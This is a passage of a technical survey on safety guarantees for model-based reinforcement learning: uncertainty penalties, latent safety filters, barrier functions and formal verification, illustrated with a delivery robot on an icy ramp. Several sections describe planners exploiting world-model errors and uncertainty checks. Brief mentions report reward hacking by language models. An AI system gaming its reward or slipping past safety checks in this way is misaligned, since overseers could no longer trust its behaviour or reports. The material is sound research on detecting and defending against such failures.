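With probability $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the inflated constraint is then safe in reality. But the penalty shrinks slowly as data is added. With 64 states, four actions and $\delta=5\%$, it is still 0.89 after 100 examples of every action in every state, and the largest possible error is only 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 7,900 examples of each. The researchers note that with penalties this large, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

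Their practical version uses a smaller penalty and adjusts its scale $\kappa$ after each episode:

$$\kappa\ \leftarrow\ \max\bigl\{0,\ \kappa+\eta\,(J_c-C)\bigr\}$$

where $J_c$ is the cost just observed and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows when the real cost exceeds the limit and shrinks when there is room to spare. In 100 random grid worlds, CAP came close to the best possible return without a single violation during training, while every fixed $\kappa$ led to violations. The theorem does not cover the adaptive version, so this result is evidence from experiment only.

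On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in 1.7 of 100 training episodes on average. FOCOPS, a method without a world model, achieved a slightly higher return but needed ten times as many steps and had about 203 violations.

The harder test was a racing game in which the car must never skid. It is closer to the planning problem here because the cross-entropy method searched for actions inside a latent world model trained on images. The penalty was the disagreement among several predictors of the next latent. CAP violated the constraint in 93 of about 200 training episodes, compared with 172 for FOCOPS after the same number of steps. CAP's violations were partly due to its having to learn about skidding from episodes in which the car skidded.

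Adapting $\kappa$ has a drawback when the hazard is rare. If the delivery robot's limit allows some cost, every accident-free trip lowers $\kappa$. After a long period of dry weather, the penalty could be close to zero on the first icy morning, and it would grow again only after a fall. With a limit of zero, as in the racing game, $\kappa$ can never shrink, but the robot may become too cautious to deliver anything.

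### Falling back on a policy known to be safe

Uncertainty is less of an obstacle if the robot always has a cautious policy to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume such a policy from the start, trained on old recordings or in a simulator. For the delivery robot, it might be a policy that always takes the long way round. Before each action, their method SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action once and following the cautious policy from then on:

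$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\bigr)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Bigr]$$

where $\sigma$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty. For a large enough $\lambda$, this pessimistic cost value is at least the expected cost under the worst dynamics still compatible with the data. The robot takes the proposed action at step $t$ only if the cost so far plus $\gamma^tQ$ is below its budget. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

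This gives a planner less to exploit than a check on complete plans, because the planner chooses only the next action and the cautious policy determines the rest of the estimate. An error in $\sigma$ at the next step can still let a bad action through, and this can happen each time the planner chooses an action.

SOOPER also discourages the agent from relying on the fallback. During training, each imagined episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives as reward a low estimate of what that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more without it.

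Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every training episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a cautious policy that is safe under every model initially considered plausible, and true dynamics that lie within the model's uncertainty range for every state and action. In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training. On a small physical race car that had to drive around tyres, it did so again and roughly doubled the return of the cautious policy over five runs. In these experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the disagreement of an ensemble, which does not automatically give a range that contains the true dynamics.

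The budget limits expected cost, so it can permit rare accidents. If a fall costs 1 and the discounted budget is 0.01, the guarantee allows about one fall in 100 trips, or more if the falls happen late, when discounting reduces their cost. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work constraints on the probability of reaching particular states.

### Adding uncertainty to the safety margin

A latent safety filter can treat uncertainty as another kind of failure. Seo and colleagues built such a filter, UNISafe, after finding that a world model could "teleport" a simulated car out of a hazard that was missing from its training data. The safety Bellman equation passes labels back to earlier states, so driving into that unfamiliar hazard can look like a way to escape a hazard the classifier recognizes.

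To detect these predictions, the researchers trained five small networks, or ten for the car, to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. The networks are separate from the world model, which would be expensive to train several times. Each network $k$ outputs a Gaussian distribution $p_k$, and the uncertainty is

$$u=H\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Bigr)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

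where $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all networks predict the same broad distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, $u$ is large.

For example, suppose two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation $s$. If their means are $2s$ apart, $u$ is 0.38. If the standard deviation is $10s$ instead and the means are still $2s$ apart, $u$ is only 0.005. The variance of the means would be the same in both cases, so it would not distinguish a noisy outcome from an unfamiliar one.

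The safety margin of a transition becomes

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\bigr\}$$

where $\kappa$ is now a fixed positive constant and $\epsilon$ a threshold. The margin is negative if the classifier labels the state unsafe or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Training the safety value function on this margin makes the filter avoid uncertain transitions and also any state from which it could no longer avoid them.

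Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult because there are no examples of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues instead calibrated on held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. For the blocks task, they took the 95th percentile of $u$ within each of 100 trajectories and set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these values. With at least 95% probability, a new trajectory of the same kind will have at least 95% of its transitions below the threshold.

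This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions but not how many unfamiliar, dangerous transitions pass the filter, which is the error that matters for safety. In a car test, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter labelled safe from 5% to 56%.

### Why the filter judges transitions

As with the adversarial plans on Wall and Cube, the predicted state can look normal on its own. The car jumps to an ordinary part of the map, and only the transition is unusual, because no recorded action moves a car that far in one step.

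Seo and colleagues compared three methods on a car whose training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. A method that estimated how common each latent was in the training data labelled 44% of unsafe states safe. The share fell to 12% when the method estimated how common each combination of latent and action was, and it was 5% with the ensemble. Starting from safe positions, the resulting backup policies stayed safe in 64%, 77% and 97% of runs, respectively.

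The researchers used the car's true position, which a real robot would not have, to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. That area was safe but absent from the data, so the filter would otherwise have treated leaving the map as a failure.

### Cars, blocks and a Jenga tower

Another car test used data that included some failures, combining 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided a round obstacle with 50 random ones. The standard latent safety filter, which ignores uncertainty, labelled 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. In runs from 181 difficult starting positions facing the obstacle, the standard filter kept 63% safe and UNISafe kept 82% safe. Across all starting positions, the figures were 98% and 97% respectively, so the benefit was confined to hard cases.

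Treating uncertainty as unsafe compensates for missing failure data but adds little once the data cover the hazard. With no random trajectories to provide examples of failure, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states) was 50% for the standard filter and 84% for UNISafe. With 500 or more random trajectories, both filters reached 97%.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each method controlled the arm from 1,000 random starting conditions.

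| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Standard latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Ensemble variance, noise included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Likelihood under the training data | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
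| World model and filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the standard filter, but it left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. The cruder ensemble measure, which does not separate noise from lack of knowledge, left 28% unfinished. It had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but that difference could be due to chance. An engineer might accept the extra unfinished runs if a dropped block were as serious as a fall from the ramp, so the better measure depends on how serious an accident is compared with an undelivered parcel.

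The gain was larger when the researchers varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Failures fell from 49% with the standard filter to 22% with UNISafe, while unfinished runs rose from 0% to 14%. With another task policy, trained by imitation on the original task, the standard filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered them to 15%, with 28% of runs unfinished.

The researchers also trained the task policy with a MOPO-style penalty based on the same measure of uncertainty. That policy failed in 63% of runs on the original blocks and 95% on the varied ones. Adding UNISafe reduced these figures to 26% and 36%. The result supports treating uncertainty as a constraint, although it comes from a single penalty weight.

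On a physical robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of runs with the standard filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The training data included 90 collapses among 720 trajectories, and the tower's arrangement hardly changed between runs. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can stop clumsy actions on a familiar tower, but the actions were recorded in advance rather than chosen by a planner that would search for UNISafe's weaknesses.

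### Why conservative value learning did worse

The last two methods in the table are pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. Conservative Q-learning lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data. During training it adds a multiple of

$$\ln\sum_a e^{Q(z,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\bigl[Q(z,a)\bigr]$$

to the loss, which pushes down high values in general and pushes up the values of recorded actions. COMBO applies the same idea to transitions imagined by a world model.

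An ordinary policy only has to rank actions correctly, so lowering all values by the same amount does no harm. A safety filter also needs each value to have the right sign, because it intervenes when the value falls below zero. The conservative loss shifts each value by an amount that depends on how common the action was, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. A rare but safe action can get a value below zero, and a common but dangerous one can get a value above it.

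Seo and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing a new threshold on held-out data, but a single threshold cannot correct for shifts that differ between actions. COMBO intervened in more than half of all steps, yet failures were as frequent as with no filter.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that training reasoning language models more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking once they continue to learn online. None of the robot experiments above tested for this, but a robot trained to stay close to old recordings could face the same problem when it starts to explore.

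### When the ensemble agrees on an error

Every ensemble method relies on its members making different mistakes. Let member $i$'s error be $b+v_i$, where $b$ is common to all members and the $v_i$ are independent, and let every part average zero. With $K$ members, the expected disagreement and the expected squared error of their average prediction are

$$\mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)\sigma_v^2,\qquad \mathbb E[\text{squared error}]=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{K}$$

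The shared error has no effect on disagreement. With five members and $\sigma_v=1$, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever the size of $b$, but the expected squared error rises from 0.2 with no shared error to 9.2 when $\sigma_b=3$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies models that score other models' answers, concludes more generally that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

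Shared errors can be large. *Wrong Together* (2026) compared different AI models that simulate people's answers and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Disagreement between the models could still identify many wrong estimates, but it worked better for differences between two quantities than for the quantities themselves. This is a drawback for a safety check, which compares each plan with a fixed threshold rather than with another plan.

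Members of a world-model ensemble are more likely to make the same errors than separately developed models are. UNISafe's networks all receive latents from one encoder and learn from the same recordings. If clear ice and wet concrete have the same latent, all five networks predict the same ordinary descent, and $u$ stays low. On Wall, penalizing ensemble disagreement removed only part of the exploitation, presumably because most members had learned from the same faulty positions.

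Even when disagreement identifies the worst predictions, it may understate their errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalizes disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors when training policies for real robots. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model of a four-legged robot. Over 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble, compared with the 68% expected of a calibrated Gaussian.

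One cause was that the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member after each step. This erased the differences between members, so their disagreement did not grow with the error. When each member continued from its own prediction instead, 33% of errors were within one standard deviation. The members also shared most of their network, and their disagreement was too small even after a single step.

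A larger penalty can correct an uncertainty estimate that is always too small by the same factor, but not one that falls further below the true error with every step. In the second case, the penalty for uncertainty would be too small in long plans. Singh found that a separate correction for each horizon fixed the share of errors within one standard deviation, but large errors were still more common than expected. He tested only one robot and one way of walking, with a small dataset. He did not train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

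The guarantees of CAP and SOOPER fail if the uncertainty estimate is smaller than the model's error. UNISafe only needs the estimate to rank predictions correctly, because it calibrates its threshold on the estimate itself. But it checks each step separately, so a plan can drift away from reality through many steps that each look familiar.

### Wrong labels and familiar accidents

Uncertainty about the dynamics does not measure whether the labels are right. Suppose the data contain hundreds of images of the robot with one wheel over the edge, and an annotator marked them all as safe. The classifier gives these images a positive margin, and the ensemble predicts the transitions accurately. Both terms in UNISafe's margin are then positive, so the filter accepts a plan that puts a wheel over the edge.

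An ensemble of classifiers would not help either, because all its members would learn the same wrong label, and more data would only make them agree more closely. Someone has to find and correct such labels. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) gives an example from another field, predicting which students will drop out. Varying the strength of a conservative penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the penalty left the conflicting labels as they were.

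Ensemble disagreement can, however, help when labels are missing. If the data contain neither images nor transitions of a wheel over the edge, the ensemble's members may disagree there and stop the robot even though the classifier gives a positive margin. This worked for the car trained without any failures.

Random accidents fall between these cases. Suppose the camera cannot distinguish ice from water and 6 of 2,000 recorded crossings end in a slide. With enough data, every network could learn that such crossings usually go well but occasionally do not, so the networks would agree and $u$ would be small. The robot has plenty of data about the average ramp but cannot tell whether the one in front of it is icy or wet. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter accounts only for the expected outcome of such randomness. A filter that guarded against bad outcomes within the predicted noise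 would be more cautious, but it might block every wet crossing.

### A search against two checks

Adding an uncertainty check makes a planner's search harder only to the extent that the two checks fail on different plans. Take the earlier example of 100 dangerous plans, each with an independent 2% chance of passing the classifier. Suppose an uncertainty check also lets through 10% of dangerous plans. If the two checks fail independently, each plan passes both with probability 0.2%, and the selected risk falls from 87% to

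$$1-0.998^{100}\approx 18\%$$

If the uncertainty check instead passes exactly the plans that the classifier wrongly labels safe, the risk stays at 87%. A shared encoder makes this more likely, because one wrong latent can cause errors in both checks.

The 10% may also be too low for the plans a search finds. A gradient planner can adjust its actions along the slope of $u$ until the networks agree, and a sampling planner discards candidates on which they disagree. Neither process makes the prediction more accurate. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's measure of disagreement to cut imagined trips short, and claims protection only where the ensemble members disagree. A planner can still exploit a false prediction if the members agree on it.

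None of the experiments above measured this directly. A suitable test would run plans in a simulator at increasing search budgets and record what share of the dangerous plans had low uncertainty. If that share grew with the budget, the planner would be exploiting the uncertainty estimate.

### Limits and possible replies

Seo and colleagues do not claim that UNISafe guarantees safety. Their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of familiar transitions, not the value function or the backup policy. They assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. They also warn that a prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong, that the next latent may not follow a Gaussian distribution, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

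One of their replies is that the robot halts and asks for help if even the backup action leads to a transition with $u>\epsilon$. In the Jenga task, the system kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting works for an arm beside a tower, but the delivery robot would have to brake to halt on an icy ramp, which could make it skid, so it would have to apply the rule before driving onto the slope.

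More data can shrink the uncertain region, and Seo and colleagues suggest using $u$ to decide what to record next. This would help the delivery robot with conditions that look unfamiliar, such as snow. It would not prompt anyone to record more data on the icy ramp if the ensemble members already agree in predicting that the ramp is dry. When the latents merge different situations, they also set a minimum on how many safe actions are refused, and no uncertainty estimate based on the same latents can go below it.

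Detecting errors that the whole ensemble shares requires evidence from outside it. An engineer could compare predictions with real crossings on cold mornings, made with the robot on a tether, and treat the ramp as unknown wherever they differ. It would be simpler to use a thermometer and forbid the ramp below 3°C. This rule would keep the robot off the ramp on many dry mornings, but no action sequence can change the temperature, so a planner could get around the rule only through an error in the robot's predicted position.

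## When a safety guarantee in the model holds in the world

A proof that a plan is safe in the world model applies to the real robot only if the model's errors stay within a known limit at every state the planner can reach. Otherwise, a delivery robot could follow a plan that was proven safe and still drive off a ramp.

### The basic condition

Let $m(x)$ be the true safety margin of a real situation $x$, which is safe if $m(x)\ge 0$, and let $\hat m(x)$ be the margin that the system predicts for it. Suppose the prediction is never too high by more than $\varepsilon$:

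$$\hat m(x)-m(x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every situation } x \text{ that the planner can reach}$$

Suppose the predicted safety margin $\hat m(x)$ never exceeds the true margin $m(x)$ by more than $\varepsilon$. If the planner accepts only plans with $\hat m(x)\ge\varepsilon$ at every step, then $m(x)\ge\hat m(x)-\varepsilon\ge 0$, so every accepted plan is safe. For example, if the system overestimates a robot's clearance from the edge of a ramp by at most 3 cm, a plan with at least 3 cm of predicted clearance at every step keeps all the wheels on the ramp.

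The condition covers every plan the search could return, so the selected risk is zero for any search budget, even if the search selects plans with large errors. Underestimates of the margin do not affect safety, but they make the planner reject good plans.

The limit $\varepsilon$ has to cover errors in both the classifier and the dynamics. Suppose the classifier $\ell$ overestimates the margin of a real latent $z$ by at most $\varepsilon_c$, its score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the predicted latent $\hat z$ lies within $d$ of the real one. Then

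$$\ell(\hat z)\ \le\ \ell(z)+Ld\ \le\ m(x)+\varepsilon_c+Ld$$

so $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_c+Ld$ is enough. The distance $d$ can grow quickly along a plan. If each step adds an error of at most $\gamma$ and the model magnifies existing errors by a factor of up to $K$, then after $t$ steps $d$ is at most $\gamma(1+K+\dots+K^{t-1})$. Over 25 steps that is $25\gamma$ for $K=1$ and $98\gamma$ for $K=1.1$.

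### Why the condition is hard to establish

A low average error does not guarantee a low $\varepsilon$. Suppose the predicted clearance is exact at 9,999 positions and one metre too high at one other. The average error is 0.1 mm, but $\varepsilon$ is one metre, and the planner will choose that position if it shortens the route.

Tests alone cannot bound the worst-case error, because the error could be larger between tested points. An engineer also needs a limit on how fast the error changes. If it changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance and every reachable state lies within $r$ of a tested one, then $\varepsilon$ is at most the largest tested error plus $Mr$. Keeping $r$ small takes too many tests. A plan with two motor commands at each of 25 steps contains 50 numbers, and trying every combination of ten values for each would mean testing $10^{50}$ plans.

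For a learned safety label, $M$ also tends to be large at the failure boundary, where it matters most, because of the jumps that Nakamura and colleagues tried to smooth.

Many hazards have only safe and unsafe labels, with no true margin for comparison. The condition then becomes that every reachable unsafe state must score below $\varepsilon$. Conformal calibration can set a threshold that most, but not necessarily all, unsafe states of a known kind score below.

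### A barrier function with room for model error

Prediction errors need not build up if the robot observes its real state after every step. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove a safety result for controllers that do this. Let $E$ be the encoder, $f$ the true dynamics under the controller and $f_z$ the latent dynamics. The result requires a limit $\gamma$ on the one-step error:

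$$\sup_x\ \bigl\|E(f(x))-f_z(E(x))\bigr\|\ \le\ \gamma$$

The controller uses a barrier function $h$, a score on latents that may fall by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step in the latent model, so $h(f_z(z))\ge(1-\alpha)h(z)$. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the real system satisfies

$$h\bigl(E(f(x))\bigr)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(E(x))-L\gamma$$

If the current score is at least $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the next score is at least $-(1-\alpha)L\gamma/\alpha-L\gamma$, which equals $-L\gamma/\alpha$ again. The score therefore never falls below that level, however long the trip. The real system stays safe if every latent that scores at or above that level is safe, so the engineer must build a margin of $L\gamma/\alpha$ into the barrier function. With $L=1$ and $\gamma=2$ cm, the margin is 4 cm for $\alpha=0.5$ and 20 cm for $\alpha=0.1$.

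Lutkus and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 apart. A disturbance of size 1 always pushed the controlled vehicle towards the other. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=2$ in the continuous-time version, the required margin was 0.5, so they designed the controller for a distance of 5. The vehicles stayed far enough apart and the controlled one reached its goal. However, the researchers designed the encoder by hand and knew the largest possible disturbance in advance.

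They also learned an encoder for a stability task, balancing a pole on a cart. They estimated the constants for this task on a grid of states and acknowledge that this does not rigorously verify the result. They leave control from camera images to future work.

The theorem also requires that no unsafe state map to a latent in its safe set. If clear ice and wet concrete have the same latent, that latent must be left out of the set, which excludes every wet ramp too. For this case, Mootz and colleagues describe a second margin, the fiber defect, which is the largest drop in true safety between two states with the same latent. If the robot would stop 2 m before the edge on wet concrete and slide 1 m past it on ice, the defect is 3 m. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

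*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar one-step bound for a learned estimate of future cost. The margin shrinks by the error in that estimate and by the prediction error. The paper calls the result conditional because its filter can still sample actions with a negative margin.

### World models that reverse a ranking

A weaker requirement would be that the model at least ranks behaviours correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this for policies and their expected discounted returns. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its return under the learned dynamics $T'$. The researchers call the two exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

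$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

An optimizer that relies on the model would then select $\pi'$, although $\pi$ is better in reality. Exploitability depends only on how the model ranks policies, so a model that overestimates every return by the same amount is not exploitable.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, where an optimizer can adjust all the action probabilities slightly in any direction. If neither model gives every policy the same return, the two models either rank all policies identically or rank at least one pair in opposite orders.

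The proof compares how the two returns change with the policy. If some small adjustment raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the two models rank the policies before and after it in opposite orders. Otherwise, the gradients of the two returns point in the same direction everywhere in the region. Since each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the two models must rank them identically. The theorem also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies, so training well does not avoid the problem.

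The title is slightly stronger than the theorem, because an imperfect model can still rank policies correctly. In one three-state example, the researchers mixed the true dynamics with 30% uniform randomness, and the ranking stayed the same within a family of policies with one adjustable probability. A model learned from data is unlikely to preserve every comparison in a large policy set.

### Finite policy sets and reward hacking

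The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking in 2022, replacing reward functions with dynamics. They showed that reversals are unavoidable on large policy sets, but that on a finite set there is always a different, non-constant reward that doesn't reverse any pair of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the finite result to rule out a degenerate case.

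For a finite set of policies, there is no guarantee that a different world model can change the ranking without reversing a pair. A counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. The first policy earns the full reward in both states, the second earns nothing in either, and the third earns the full reward in only one. The third policy ranks between the other two whatever the dynamics, so no world model can change the ranking.

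No model of that task is exploitable, so this is less worrying than it may sound. It also does not show that exploitation is inevitable when a planner chooses from a short list. The researchers leave open which finite sets of policies allow a model to rank the policies differently without reversing any pair.

They also prove that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. They keep the true dynamics and define a second reward as the difference between how often $\pi'$ and $\pi$ take each action in each state. Under this reward $\pi'$ has the higher return, while under the original reward $\pi$ does. However, not every case of reward hacking corresponds to a case of model exploitation. If the rewards and policies ignore the state, the dynamics don't affect returns, so reward hacking is possible but model exploitation is not.

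### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the researchers also define a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if each prefers a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. No such reversal is possible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, is at most

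$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

To derive this, write $h$ for the effective horizon. A known result, the simulation lemma, limits the difference between a policy's two returns to

$$B=\frac{h(h-1)\delta}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

If the models disagreed about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, the prediction errors for the two policies would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Their sum is at most $2B$, so the models can't disagree that much about both policies when $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula.

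For a tolerance of 1, the reward of one perfect step, the safe horizon is $1+1/\sqrt\delta$. A model error of 1% allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so a horizon roughly ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that less accurate models call for shorter horizons.

The bound is tight but of little use for a predictor that outputs a single latent. Total variation distance treats any two different points as maximally far apart, so even a slightly wrong prediction has $\delta=1$, which gives a safe horizon of only $1+\varepsilon$. The error measure of Lutkus and colleagues suits such predictors better because it depends on how far the prediction is from the real latent. The exploitability theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions.

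### Applying the result to accidents

The theorems concern returns, and the researchers do not use them to bound safety violations. But they also apply to safety if each step's reward is 1 minus a safety cost between 0 and 1. The return is then a constant minus the expected discounted cost, so when the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, it rates the more dangerous one as safer.

If an accident carries a penalty of 1 and ends the trip, a tolerance of 1 is useless, since no policy can incur a larger penalty. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a model error of 1%, the safe horizon is 1.6 steps. Extending the horizon to about ten steps requires reducing the error to 0.01%.

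Because a safety check compares each policy with a fixed limit, it needs a bound on the error itself and not only a correct ranking. For accidents that happen at most once, there is a simple one. Imagine a real and a predicted trip under the same policy, with the random outcomes matched as closely as possible. They diverge at each step with probability at most $\delta$, and from then on their costs differ by at most 1. Their expected discounted costs therefore differ by at most

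$$\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\delta=(h-1)\,\delta$$

With an effective horizon of ten steps and a model error of 0.1%, this margin is 0.9 percentage points. A policy meets the limit in reality if its predicted discounted accident risk is at least that far below the limit. This applies the basic condition to a whole policy instead of a single state, and it also requires knowing the worst-case error, which is hard to measure.

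### Plans certified inside the model

Younger's gradient-based planner certifies a plan if the planner's repeated approximations have converged and the plan meets the barrier condition at every step. A certified plan is feasible in the learned model, and no small change to it would noticeably improve the predicted return. The method assumes that the data contain both safe steps and violations, and that each observation includes a measured distance to the nearest hazard.

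Younger states that the certificate does not extend to the environment. For the version that starts from a sampled plan, the table lists the share of certified steps next to the violation rates given earlier.

| Task | Buffer around hazards | Steps with a certified plan | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | None | 97% | 57% |
| Simpler | 0.5 m | 58% | 7% |
| More crowded | None | 81% | 37% |
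| More crowded | 0.5 m | 61% | 43% |

On the simpler task without a buffer ($\varepsilon = 0$), the planner certified nearly every plan, yet more than half of the episodes ended in a violation. Any overestimate of the clearance can then lead the planner to certify a plan that ends in a collision.

The result of Lutkus and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the buffer a guarantee would need. Younger's barrier function has $L\le1.5$ in the models used for the table, and $\alpha=0.05$, so the buffer would have to be 30 times the largest one-step latent error. A buffer of 0.5 m would cover errors of up to about 0.017 in a latent space whose 32 coordinates each lie between −1 and 1. This assumes that the learned distance to the hazard is exact and that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

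The learned barrier does not guarantee safety, but it still helps predict violations. With a buffer of at least 0.1 m, a violation soon followed about one in 30 plans that failed the barrier condition, compared with one in 2,000 that met it. An engineer could therefore use a failed condition to trigger a fallback.

Younger also tested whether the gradient-based planner exploited errors in predicted return more than sampling planners did, and found no sign that it did. All the planners overestimated their discounted return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. Much of this overestimate comes from training the value function to predict the better outcomes in the data.

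That test provides little evidence about safety errors because it included only steps that came at least 299 steps before the end of an episode. About two thirds of violations with a buffer happened in the first 300 steps, so most episodes with a violation contributed almost nothing to the comparison.

### Calibrated tubes around a plan

Nath and colleagues use a calibrated error instead of the worst-case error. Their planner, SLS², chooses a trajectory together with feedback corrections that steer the system back towards it. The latents that the planner keeps safe form a tube around the trajectory, and this tube must also stay within the region of latent space that the calibration data cover.

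The guarantee comes from dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the plan's $T$ steps. Each step gets an error set that should contain the real error with probability at least $1-\delta/T$. By the union bound, all $T$ errors then stay within their sets with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, if a ten-step plan may fail 10% of the time, each step may fail 1% of the time.

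The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The errors during planned motion are exchangeable with the calibration errors.
- The error sets around the planned trajectory contain the ones that apply at the states the system actually visits.
- The feedback corrections keep the system in the tube for every permitted error, under a linear approximation of the learned dynamics.

The second assumption holds automatically in two of the three test tasks, where the error set has the same size and shape everywhere. In the third task, the error sets leave out the error of the linear approximation unless the engineer enlarges them to cover it.

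The theorem also covers only the dynamics. It shows that the latent stays in the tube, but whether the tube is safe depends on the classifier. The classifier has a separate conformal threshold, which does not account for the planner's selection.

The main text describes the calibration transitions as held out, while the appendix states that they came from "the same expert rollouts used to train the models". If the model had trained on those transitions themselves, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the tubes would be too narrow.

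Nath and colleagues set the error level to 10% for a two-jointed arm and for carrying a cube, and to 40% for moving a rope over an obstacle. If these are failure probabilities for a whole plan, as in the theorem, the rope guarantee allows the system to leave the tube in up to 40% of cases. If they apply to each step, the union bound over ten steps gives no guarantee for the cube or the rope.

The results were much better than the guarantee requires. In 35 runs per task, SLS² had no violations with the arm or the rope. Without tubes, which allow for prediction errors, the same planner was also safe in every run with the arm, but in only 69% to 78% of runs with the rope. The tubes therefore helped with the rope, as they had with the cube. With no violations in 35 runs, the true violation rate on either task could still be about 8%.

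### Verifying AI systems against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, and a safety specification describes the property the system should have. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. For the delivery robot, the specification could be that no wheel crosses the edge of the ramp.

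To narrow the gap between model and reality, under the proposal the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. A model of the ramp could allow any friction between that of dry concrete and that of clear ice. A verifier would then accept only plans that are safe across that range, and the robot would probably take the long way round even on dry days. The model may leave out details that do not affect the specification.

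In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort identifying specific threats directly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, Dickson expects that accurate models and data about initial conditions would be very difficult to obtain. In the icy ramp example, the physics of sliding is well understood, but the robot does not know one initial condition, whether there is ice in front of it.

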